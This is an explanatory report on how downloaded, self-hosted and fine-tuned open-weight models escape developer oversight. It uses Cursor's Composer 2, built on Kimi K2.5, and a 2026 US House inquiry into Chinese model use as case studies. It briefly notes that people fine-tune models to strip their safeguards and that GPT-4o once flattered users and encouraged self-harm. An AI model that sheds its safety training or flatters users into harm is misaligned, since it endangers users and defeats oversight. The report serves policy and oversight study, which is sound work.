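# Privately used and fine-tuned open AI models as a gap in oversight

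## What oversight can see, and what it loses when a model is downloaded

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking its developer. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are all open-weight models. Companies, universities, public bodies and hobbyists run such models on their own machines and retrain them for their own purposes, often without telling the developer, a regulator or the public. Most of this private use is lawful and ordinary. But much of the oversight that developers and governments have devised for AI relies on users reaching the model through a company, which they no longer need to do once they have downloaded it.

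The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, describes degrees of openness, starting with models that no outsider can use. Under hosted access, people use a model through a company's servers, either in a chat application or by sending requests from their own software. Some companies also let customers retrain a hosted model within limits. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights. A few developers also publish the training data and code. Most do not, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than the common "open source". Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licence conditions and were released without the code that trained them.

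Self-hosting means running a model on machines the user owns or rents, rather than through a service run by the model's developer. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, or a volunteer group might adapt one to a language that the large companies neglect. The original is called the base model, the result a derivative, and whoever made the change a downstream modifier. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied open-weight models for the White House. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), found that customising a model typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch. The agency expected the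 difference to grow.

### One request by two routes

If a hospital administrator wants to use a hosted model to turn a doctor's notes into a letter for the patient, she first opens an account, which gives the company running the service her name, email address and probably payment card details. The company may also verify her identity through a know-your-customer check. When she sends the notes, they arrive on the company's servers, where the company can log them and watch for misuse. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists the hardware, the incoming prompt, the model's internal computations and the output as levels at which this monitoring can happen. Filters may check the notes on the way in and the letter on the way out. If her requests began to look like fraud, the company could slow them down, refuse them or close her account, and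 it would still have any logs of what she had sent.

Now the hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own server. The administrator needs no account with the developer, so the developer doesn't know who the administrator is and has no account to ban. The notes stay on the hospital's machines, so the developer sees neither the prompt nor the letter. A log exists only if the hospital keeps one, and it belongs to the hospital. Outside the hospital, the only record may be one more download in a public count. The developer may have published a filter with the weights, but the hospital decides whether to switch it on. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a paper on the security of fully transparent language models, lists rate limits, withdrawal of access and output filtering among the defences that stop working when a user runs the model locally. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight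 AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about know-your-customer checks, misuse monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies, all of which need a service that the developer controls.

In practice, a downloaded model may still run on an outside company's hardware. A hospital that rents a server from a cloud company, for example, leaves an account and a bill there. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) treats such external infrastructure as the one exception to the rule that no outside organisation can limit or oversee what someone does with downloaded weights. Some users need it because their models are too large for their own hardware. Most of the models in the study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) and could probably run on a single graphics processor or a small cluster,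 but the largest open models need much more computing power.

Hosted services have blind spots too. When a firm builds a hosted model into its own product, the model's developer receives the requests but may know little about the people behind them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, describes the hosted provider's view of actual downstream use as narrow. But the provider can still see some of that use and has a means of stopping the user.

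### Six observation points

People can still discover private use without the developer's log. An observation point is a place where an outsider could notice someone using or modifying a model, and six of these matter.

| Observation point | Who can look | What they would see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's service | The developer, and any authority entitled to its records | Accounts, prompts, outputs and payments under hosted access; nothing from a copy that runs elsewhere |
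| The model repository | Anyone, for the public pages; the site's operator, for account records | Download counts, uploaded derivatives, and whatever the uploader chose to write about them |
| The computing provider | The cloud company, and any authority to which it must report | Who rented the machines, how many and for how long; much less about what ran on them |
| The product or its outputs | Customers, competitors, journalists, researchers | A model's name left in the software, characteristic answers, a watermark, a statistical likeness to a known base model |
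| People and documents inside the organisation | Staff, auditors, investigators, and readers of anything the organisation publishes | Contracts, engineering records, testimony, papers that name the base model |
| Traces left by an incident | Victims, security firms, police | Files on a seized or compromised machine, generated material, remains of the tools used |

The repository, a site such as Hugging Face where people download models and upload modified versions, is the easiest of these to consult, but it covers only what people choose to upload. Someone who modifies a model can keep the new version private, and a download count does not show who downloaded the file or whether they ran it. Even the public uploads are hard to police. Casper and colleagues note that these platforms can struggle to find and remove uploads that break their rules, and that continuously monitoring the whole collection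 would mean handling perhaps thousands of new models a day.

Computing providers can help with oversight only when someone rents computing from them. A product may reveal very little about the model behind it, since a firm can build a closed consumer service on an open base model, as NTIA described in 2024. Developers can embed identifying marks in a model or its outputs, but routine changes such as fine-tuning or compression can make those marks undetectable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares techniques for tracing models to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which investigators find useful even though people can get around it with some effort. Looking inside an organisation requires either a legal power to demand documents or someone willing to talk. The traces of an incident may be the most detailed evidence, but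 they become available only after something has gone wrong.

### Unknown users, unknown modifications, unknown effects

The claim that nobody knows what happens to open models covers three separate gaps, and closing one can leave the other two unchanged.

Unknown users are people and organisations that run a model without any outsider knowing. Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) encountered this gap when they tried to measure the benefits of open models. People use the models all over the internet, and no single hub or organisation holds the data. The researchers therefore worked from published papers, which cover only users who had already disclosed what they were using.

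Regulators may know who is using a model without knowing how it has been modified. A firm may say openly that it builds on Qwen but keep its fine-tuning data private. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls this a "regulatory blind spot", in which the changes that matter most are too small for regulators to notice. A rule that classifies models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, is likely to miss a change that needs so little of it. The paper nevertheless argues against restricting open releases, because hosted models that customers can fine-tune have the same weakness. That is a reasonable argument about safeguards but a weaker one about visibility, because a company that offers hosted fine-tuning receives the customer's training data and knows which account sent it, even if it fails to recognise what the data is for.

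People can modify open-weight models to remove their safeguards, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models fine-tuned for that purpose already exist. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can erode a model's safety training, and a downstream modifier who never tests for this won't know there is anything to disclose.

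Unknown effects are consequences that nobody traces back to a model. A hosted provider can attach a watermark or label to everything its service generates, but the operator of a local copy can leave it off, and a developer who comes across harmful material has no log to compare it with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone has modified an open model for a harmful purpose. A flaw in a popular base model can also appear in many products at once, and there is no list of those products. The gap hides benefits as well as harms, so weighing them against each other is partly guesswork.

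Each observation point fills only some of these gaps. A derivative on a public repository shows that a model was modified, but not who runs it. A cloud bill identifies a customer but doesn't show any changes they made to a model. An incident reveals an effect, sometimes without identifying the user or the model.

### Why nobody can call a released model back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Because OpenAI controlled which version ChatGPT ran, it could change the model for everyone who used it there. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights and which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same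 fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to use it, but it could not have changed the copies they had already downloaded.

Removing a model from a repository makes copies harder to find, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. More determined users can look for a copy that someone else has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Some releases never depended on a repository. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party can stop the traffic. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers of a harmful model halt downloads to slow its spread and offer a safer replacement to make it obsolete sooner. Both measures depend on users preferring the new model to the old.

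A fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers adopt it. The original developer has no list of these downstream developers, so it cannot warn them individually or find out how many have adopted the fix. It has full control only over what it decides before release. For this reason, Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners first tested it under controlled conditions, hosted access followed, and the company released the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

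The same permanence attracts many users. Researchers can repeat experiments on a downloaded copy indefinitely, but they lose that ability with a hosted model once its developer retires the version they used. *Can Open Be Too Open?* notes that this independence is only partial, because users who cannot train models still depend on the developer for newer and better ones.

### Ordinary reasons for keeping a model to oneself

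Confidentiality is the most obvious reason to run a model locally. The hospital in the example above may not want its patients' notes on another company's servers, and a bank has similar concerns about its customers' accounts. NTIA singled out healthcare and finance as industries in which running a model locally can matter for data protection. *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, adds national security to the list. Some users also run models locally because they have no reliable internet connection. Keeping prompts on the hospital's own machines protects patients' privacy but also prevents the developer from monitoring them, so a rule requiring local users to report their prompts would remove much of the reason for running the model locally.

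Starting from open weights also saves an organisation the cost of training a model from scratch, and lets it adapt an existing model to a task or language too small to interest the original developer.

The evidence is firmer for research. Miller and colleagues reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models, and found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. They compared these with 137 papers that used closed models, and sorted the uses into eight kinds. Five were possible only with the weights: continuing a model's general training on new material, compressing it, combining it with other models, modifying its structure, and measuring how it performs on particular hardware. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, mostly needed the weights because hosted services offer only limited versions of them. The eighth,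 entering text and studying the output, did not need the weights, and it was nearly all that users of closed models did.

The study looked only at published research, so its sample leans towards academics, who publish more than companies do, and it cannot show how a bank or a ministry uses an open model. It does show that hosted access would be a poor substitute for many researchers, including those who audit models by examining their internals.

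### How the concern developed

In December 2023, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues argued in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that oversight would get harder as fine-tuning got cheaper. They pointed to methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's weights. One such method cut the number of parameters trained in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, by a factor of about ten thousand with no apparent loss in performance. They also expected groups of people to share the work by pooling computers over the internet or by merging models that each had fine-tuned separately.

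The paper argues that more people will become able to produce capable models, and that some of those models will warrant tests for dangerous abilities. Good tests are slow and expensive, and often need outside experts in several fields. Imposing that expense on scattered, possibly anonymous developers is hard, and an organisation that offered to do the testing itself might not keep up with the number of models. Parts of this argument are conjecture, as the paper acknowledges. It calls large-scale merging highly speculative, and says that the models available at the time did not seem helpful for the chemical attack it uses as its example of misuse. It also gives weight to the benefits of cheap fine-tuning, including safety research by people without large budgets.

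In July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments, NTIA addressed whether the US government should restrict open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and it advised the government to monitor the models without restricting them for now. Officials would collect evidence through audits, research and risk indicators, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act, possibly by limiting access, if the risks clearly enough outweighed the benefits. The agency thought an immediate ban would cut off the evidence needed for a sound decision.

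NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Its advice is only partly compatible with its statement, in the same document, that running models locally limits anyone's ability to monitor use. Officials can download an open model to test its capabilities, and they can track how long open models take to match closed ones, but neither method shows them what people are doing with the models.

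In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open models lagged closed ones by less than a year, and stated that people can use and modify open-weight models without oversight by the original developer. *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) argued that governance was lagging on how, when and whether to release powerful models openly, and proposed tiers of release that would depend on demonstrated safety. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025 and found no mention of staged release or methods for tracing derivatives, though they caution that developers may do things they do not write down.

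By November 2026, people in the industry were describing this problem too. Tse and colleagues, including three co-authors who work at Z.AI, list "loss of visibility for developers" among the risks of open release. They say developers have no central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or pass on a model after downloading it. They propose relying on indirect signals instead: technical monitoring of derivatives on public sites, shared warnings about incidents, and inference from the abuse that providers of comparable hosted models detect on their own services. They write that these signals can reveal some kinds of misuse but do not close the gap.

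## Cursor's Composer 2: a base model revealed by its name

Cursor is a program that software developers use to write code with the help of AI models. On 19 March 2026 its maker, the San Francisco company Anysphere, released a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A user found this out within hours because the label that Cursor's software used to request the model contained Kimi's name. SpaceX has since bought Anysphere, and on 30 November Cursor became Grok Build, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

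### The launch and the discovery

Cursor also offers its customers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell competing coding tools. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes how this made Cursor's prices and margins depend on its rivals. A cheaper model of its own would reduce that dependence. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026), published on launch day, described Composer 2 as an attempt to keep pace with both companies.

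Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, attributed the model's improvement to the company's "first continued pretraining run", followed by reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining extends a model's general training with new material. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. A specialist could infer from the word "continued" that Cursor had started from an existing model, but Cursor did not say which one. Co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 was trained only on code and could not write poems. His claim about the training can describe only Cursor's part of it, because the base model, Kimi K2.5, is a general model that also handles images and video.

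A developer who posts as Fynn inspected the requests Cursor's software was sending and found the model identifier `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`, which VentureBeat printed in full. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote, in a post that drew 2.6 million views. Composer 1.5, the previous version, had blocked this kind of inspection. Fynn thought the change was probably an oversight, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

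By then the company had confirmed the finding. Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, acknowledged the Kimi base within hours. Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model from the start. On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced on his blog. Moonshot said Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

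It is less clear how much Moonshot's staff knew beforehand. The Decoder credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model, VentureBeat credits Fynn, and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users in general. If The Decoder is right, at least some people at Moonshot did not know about the arrangement. Fireworks certainly knew, because it was running the model.

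### What the identifier gave away

Neither company has explained the identifier piece by piece. Some of it is easy to read and some is guesswork.

| Part | Likely meaning | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| `accounts/anysphere/models` | A model stored under Anysphere's account on a hosting service | Which service, and on what terms |
| `kimi-k2p5` | Kimi K2.5, with "p" for the decimal point | Whether the weights really came from that model |
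| `rl` | Reinforcement learning | How much, on what data, and whether other training came first |
| `0317` | Probably 17 March, two days before the launch | Whether this was the date of training, upload or something else |
| `s515` | Possibly a step or snapshot number | Nearly everything |
| `fast` | The faster variant that Cursor made the default | Whether the standard variant had the same base |

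The identifier was a strong lead, since a company has little reason to name its own model after a competitor's. But an engineer can give a model any name, or keep an old name after changing the base, and Fynn could see the request leaving the program but not the weights on the server that answered it. The identifier became firm evidence only when Robinson, Sanger and Moonshot confirmed it. No one could have told from the identifier alone whether the use was licensed.

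Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", as the model's identifier suggests. But the identifier omits the continued pretraining that Cursor did before the reinforcement learning.

### How much of Composer 2 came from Kimi

Robinson replied that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute on the model as Moonshot had. That ratio matters under the European rule for firms that modify a model, which a later section covers. Outsiders cannot check Robinson's figure because Cursor has not published the underlying totals.

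Later in March, the company published a much fuller account, the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The report names the base as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. Cursor had also considered GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, two other Chinese open-weight models. Kimi scored highest on a test of coding knowledge, with 83.2%, but DeepSeek was better at tracking successive edits to a file and at predicting the text of Cursor's private code. Cursor chose Kimi because it performed well overall and ran efficiently on the company's systems.

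The report also gives scores for both the base and the finished model. On CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from the work of Cursor's own engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software faults, depends on which score is used for Kimi. Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi scored 65.1 in Cursor's setup and 73.0 in Moonshot's published result. So Cursor's training made a large difference on the work it was aimed at and perhaps very little on SWE-bench Multilingual. "Just Kimi" was unfair to Cursor, but a quarter of the compute is also a poor measure of how much Composer 2 owed to Moonshot, because everything Cursor added was built on Moonshot's weights.

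Fireworks could see this work more closely than a computing provider usually can. During the reinforcement learning, it ran the copies of the model that attempted the practice tasks, and Cursor sent it updated weights after every training step. Fireworks therefore knew who the customer was, which base model Cursor was using and that Cursor was modifying it, at a time when the public knew none of this.

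When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it kept Sanger's promise by including "Built on Kimi K2.5" in the launch notice on its forum. A product page, Cursor's *Composer*, adds that 85% of the model's compute went into Cursor's additional training. If Cursor counted compute the same way for both models, its additional training grew from about three times the base's compute to nearly six times. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, still lists the data for that training as undisclosed. In early April, the original launch post for Composer 2 linked to the technical report but still did not mention Kimi.

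### A licence that asked for the name

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 under a modified MIT licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed work, as long as copies carry the copyright notice. Cursor's customers send requests to Composer 2 but never receive a copy of its weights, so that condition would not have required Cursor to show them the notice.

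Moonshot's modification to the MIT licence can apply to such a product. The company introduced the clause with an earlier model, in Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), and the licence for Kimi K2.5 has the same clause with the newer name. The clause covers the model and "any derivative works". A company that uses them in a commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users, or with more than 20 million US dollars in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the model's name on the product's user interface.

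Cursor had a little over a million daily users in March 2026, which suggests that it was far below the first threshold. It was well above the second, with revenue in February running at about $2 billion a year, or $167 million a month, more than eight times the limit. Its revenue later rose further. SpaceX told US securities regulators that Cursor had brought in $608 million between 14 August and the end of September, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

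Those sums cover all of Cursor, including customers who mainly use other companies' models. But the clause counts the revenue of the product that contains the model, in this case Cursor, so Composer 2 triggered it, going by the wording alone.

It is less clear whether the clause bound Cursor. A copyright holder can offer a business partner different terms from those it offers the public, and The Decoder reports that Cursor's commercial licence ran through Fireworks. Moonshot called the use authorised but did not mention the display requirement, so the partnership may have waived it. VentureBeat wrote only that Cursor may not have been meeting the requirement at first.

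Only Moonshot, as the copyright holder, could have enforced the clause, and it had little reason to start a dispute with a partner that was using its model so prominently. A customer who wanted to know what was inside Composer 2 had no claim under a licence between other companies. The clause may not last. In July 2025 Stef, in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked an Open Source Initiative mailing list about the objection that it was an extra restriction incompatible with open source. Moonshot changed its licence a year later for Kimi K3, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

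### Whether customers should have been told

Composer 2 can read and edit a company's code and run commands on its systems, so a business that vets its suppliers has good reason to ask who trained the model. Customers who know the name of the base model can look up what outside testers have found in it. Without that name, some 50,000 business customers had to rely on Cursor's own description. VentureBeat adds that government and corporate buyers increasingly care where their software comes from, particularly if it comes from China. The same concern led to the congressional inquiry into Anysphere, which the next section describes.

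That concern can confuse where the weights came from with where the data goes. Moonshot said that Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks, and no published account of the episode describes customers' code going to Moonshot. There is also some evidence that knowing about the Kimi base would not have changed many customers' decisions. Cursor confirmed the base in March and named it again when it launched Composer 2.5 in May, yet between mid-August and the end of September it was earning revenue at more than twice its February rate. This evidence is weak because Cursor also sells access to other models, and its total revenue could have grown even if some cautious customers left.

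In Cursor's defence, Moonshot published the weights so that others could build on them, and its statement welcomed Cursor's use of them. No law required Cursor to name its base model. The Decoder calls fine-tuning a strong open model common practice and often the smarter choice for a firm whose strength is building an editor.

All of this is a better justification for using Kimi than for failing to disclose it. The Decoder objected only that Cursor had put its brand on someone else's base model without saying so, and Sanger conceded as much. Cursor could easily have told customers, as it did for Composer 2.5 in one bullet point. Why it didn't is a matter of inference. The Decoder suspects that Cursor did not want to admit it could not build a leading model from scratch. VentureBeat points to the awkwardness of a Chinese supplier and to a valuation of nearly $30 billion that rested on Cursor's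 standing as an AI research company. Either motive would make the omission more than an oversight, but Sanger publicly explained it only as a mistake.

### A label the company could have changed

If Anysphere had chosen an uninformative identifier, such as "composer-2-fast", Fynn might have had no reason to look further. The discovery also depended on Cursor's software running on customers' computers and sending its requests from there, which gave customers a chance to see them.

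Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5, shows how easily both conditions can fail. It ran in the same product as Composer 2 but blocked the inspection that exposed Composer 2's base model. Cursor's technical report gives test scores for Composer 1.5 but does not name a base model for it. A bank that fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 for its own staff would be even harder to notice, because it would not sell the model in a product that outsiders could inspect.

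## The US House investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

In April 2026, the chairs of two US House committees began asking American companies about their use of Chinese AI models. By November, they could report how many customer-service exchanges Airbnb handled with such models each day and how long DoorDash would need to replace one. The companies supplied these figures, which were not in any public record, because the chairs asked.

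Andrew Garbarino chairs the Committee on Homeland Security, and John Moolenaar chairs the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, often called the Select Committee on China. Both are Republicans, and they produced the inquiry's report. They worry mainly that American businesses will come to depend on China for their AI.

### From the first letters to the report

The inquiry began with two companies whose use of Chinese models was already public. The chairs announced their letters to Anysphere and Airbnb on 29 April, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The letter to Anysphere concerned Composer 2, which a user had discovered the month before was built on Kimi. In the letter to Airbnb, the chairs quoted the company's public explanation that it preferred Alibaba's Qwen to American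 alternatives because it was "fast and cheap".

At the end of July the chairs asked the food delivery company DoorDash for similar information. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) says they had by then held "productive discussions" with the first two firms. The chairs told DoorDash that they wanted to establish a factual record, and they accepted that a company might choose a Chinese model because it was capable, cheap and easy to customise. Neither announcement mentions a subpoena, the formal order with which a House committee can demand documents or testimony, but companies that receive a letter from a committee chair know that one may follow.

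All three firms provided documents and briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an account of the findings by the Indian news agency IANS. Staff also reviewed written answers and the firms' internal evaluations of models, and drew on classified briefings, consultations with AI developers, and closed meetings with federal agencies and academics. The committee published the result on 20 November 2026 as *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report with a separate classified annex.

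In the foreword, the chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The full title of a press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

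For this purpose, the chairs asked about Chinese models, so a company that had privately retrained Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss had nothing to report. They were not pursuing misconduct by the three firms, which they present as "illustrative, not exhaustive" case studies. The news site Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 pages of the report for *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) and found no allegation there that any of the firms had broken a law.

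### What each firm disclosed

Airbnb said it runs customised versions of Qwen on the servers of US-based providers. One powers an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned for the task, summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Guests could have learned from Airbnb's public remarks that Qwen was involved in customer service, but they were unlikely to guess that a second model was summarising calls.

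Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses only a limited number of Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). This is compatible with the House figures, since two models are a limited number and 250,000 summaries a day may be a small share of Airbnb's AI use. The inquiry's figures cover only the Chinese models, so that share can't be calculated without the company's total.

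DoorDash gave the broadest answer. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way. Bot Mutiny explains that DoorDash set the threshold for "non-trivial" at $5,000 in computing and serving costs. The count depends heavily on that threshold. If a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour, $5,000 pays for 2,500 hours, or more than three months of continuous use, so a small model could do a lot of work without being counted.

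DoorDash also estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, which the chairs cite as evidence of dependence. But DoorDash said it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. This weakens the comparison with Huawei, because rural carriers could not have replaced their radio equipment that quickly. The chairs have a stronger case about later versions of the models. They note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

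The inquiry added less about Anysphere than about Airbnb or DoorDash, although all three companies briefed staff and handed over documents. The letter to Anysphere was prompted by the question of whether it had built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. The report finds that it had, citing the company's technical report and press coverage, both of which were public before the first letter went out.

### Why spending figures miss this use

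A company that uses a hosted model usually pays the model's developer or a reseller for the requests it sends. Those payments appear in the company's accounts and the developer's revenue, and surveys of business spending can detect them. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. They pay for computing instead, and a bill for rented graphics processors looks much the same whether the processors run Qwen or Llama. An analyst who measured Chinese AI use in the United States by Alibaba's American sales would therefore count no use at Airbnb. IANS also concludes that spending figures can be a poor measure of how widely companies use the technology.

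DoorDash could apply a spending cut-off only because it can see how much it spends on computing for each model. To do the same, an outsider would need DoorDash's internal accounts or detailed records from whoever hosts the models. Anysphere is a partial exception because of its commercial arrangement through Fireworks.

The committees acknowledge that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But it also removes the foreign transaction that officials might otherwise have noticed.

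The report's first finding is that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is "hard to track". One reason is that there is no payment to trace. The chairs give another in the foreword: someone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from, and tracing those derivatives is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. A carrier's Huawei radio, for example, could be traced through its supplier or invoice, or found on a tower. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief without the chairs' political purpose, also calls the adoption of open models inherently hard to measure. For the economy as a whole, the chairs resort to download counts, whose weaknesses a later section examines.

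### "Know What Is Running"

The report groups its 12 recommendations under five headings, the second of which is "Know What Is Running". Two of the recommendations listed in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) directly address that aim: a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials", which would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins.

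Manufacturers have long used bills of materials, or parts lists, and software companies now make them for the code libraries inside a program. When someone finds a flaw in a library, a customer with these lists can search them for affected products instead of writing to every supplier. An AI version would list models in the same way. The table uses an illustrative layout to show what an entry for Composer 2 might have contained at its launch, based on facts that came out later.

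| Item | Entry for Composer 2 | What a buyer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI | Look up what outside testers have found in it |
| Changes | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning by Anysphere | Ask whether anyone repeated the tests afterwards |
| Host | Fireworks AI | Check which company receives the buyer's code |
| Terms of use | A commercial agreement through Fireworks | Ask what happens if the agreement ends |

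In the House report, the chairs cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. If testers found this fault in Kimi K2.5, a bank that used Composer 2 and had the list would know the same day that it should test its coding assistant, though the list couldn't show whether the fault had survived Anysphere's training.

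Such a list has to grow each time a company modifies the model. The first developer publishes the model with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, which anyone with an exact copy can check. A company that fine-tunes the model adds an entry that names the base model and describes the change. But fine-tuning alters the weights, so the new model no longer matches the original fingerprint, and from then on the list relies on modifiers to report the base truthfully. If one of them leaves it out, every later company may repeat the error without knowing. A common standard would specify what each entry must contain, but it couldn't restore information that someone chose to leave out.

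A parts list goes with a product from seller to buyer, so it would miss models that a company runs only for itself, such as the one Airbnb uses to summarise calls. The equivalent for private use is an inventory, which an organisation keeps of the models on its own systems. To answer the committees, DoorDash must have compiled something close to one. But its answer counted models it had authorised, and an inventory of approved models would miss any that an engineer downloaded without asking.

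The chairs also want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. An agency can enforce such a rule only if it knows which models it already uses. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations. Contractors have a harder time knowing which models they use, because a model may be part of a product they bought from someone else.

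### The plan for disclosure on company websites

Shortly before the House report came out, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a disclosure requirement of its own. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed making US companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese AI models. Companies such as Airbnb would have to post the information on their websites. In November it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support inside the administration, or whether it would become a formal rule if officials went ahead.

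The plan would leave companies free to use the models. According to AsiaOne, officials hoped to discourage their use by "name and shame" while avoiding new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. A notice on a website would mostly expose companies to public criticism, whereas a bill of materials gives buyers the technical information they need.

Moolenaar welcomed the discussions. He called disclosure an important step in managing the risks of Chinese models, and said that some risks remain even when a company runs them on its own infrastructure. Commenting on the House report, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that he expects companies to ignore security whenever doing so lowers their initial costs. If he is right, few companies will volunteer the information, which is an argument for requiring them to disclose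 it.

The Chinese Embassy in Washington said Beijing opposes politicizing trade and technology, which would "only stifle global AI advances". Airbnb said most of its models are American and that it uses the Chinese ones only through approved US providers that keep its data separate. Reuters got no immediate response from DoorDash, Moonshot or SpaceX, Anysphere's new owner.

As Reuters described it, the plan had no minimum level of use. DoorDash's $5,000 line shows why it would need one. Without a minimum, a company would have to report a model that one engineer had tried for an hour, and readers would learn little from a long list of such trials about what the business relies on. Officials would also have to decide whether buying a product counts as use. If it did, every business that used Composer 2 might have had to post a notice about Kimi.

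### What counts as a Chinese model

The word "Chinese" would be harder to define than the threshold. Qwen is clearly a Chinese model when Alibaba publishes it. But Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns Reuters, also uses Qwen, and a spokesperson said it had "substantially retrained" the model to meet its own standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality. The company runs the retrained model entirely on its own infrastructure. That model could reasonably be called Chinese, Canadian or both.

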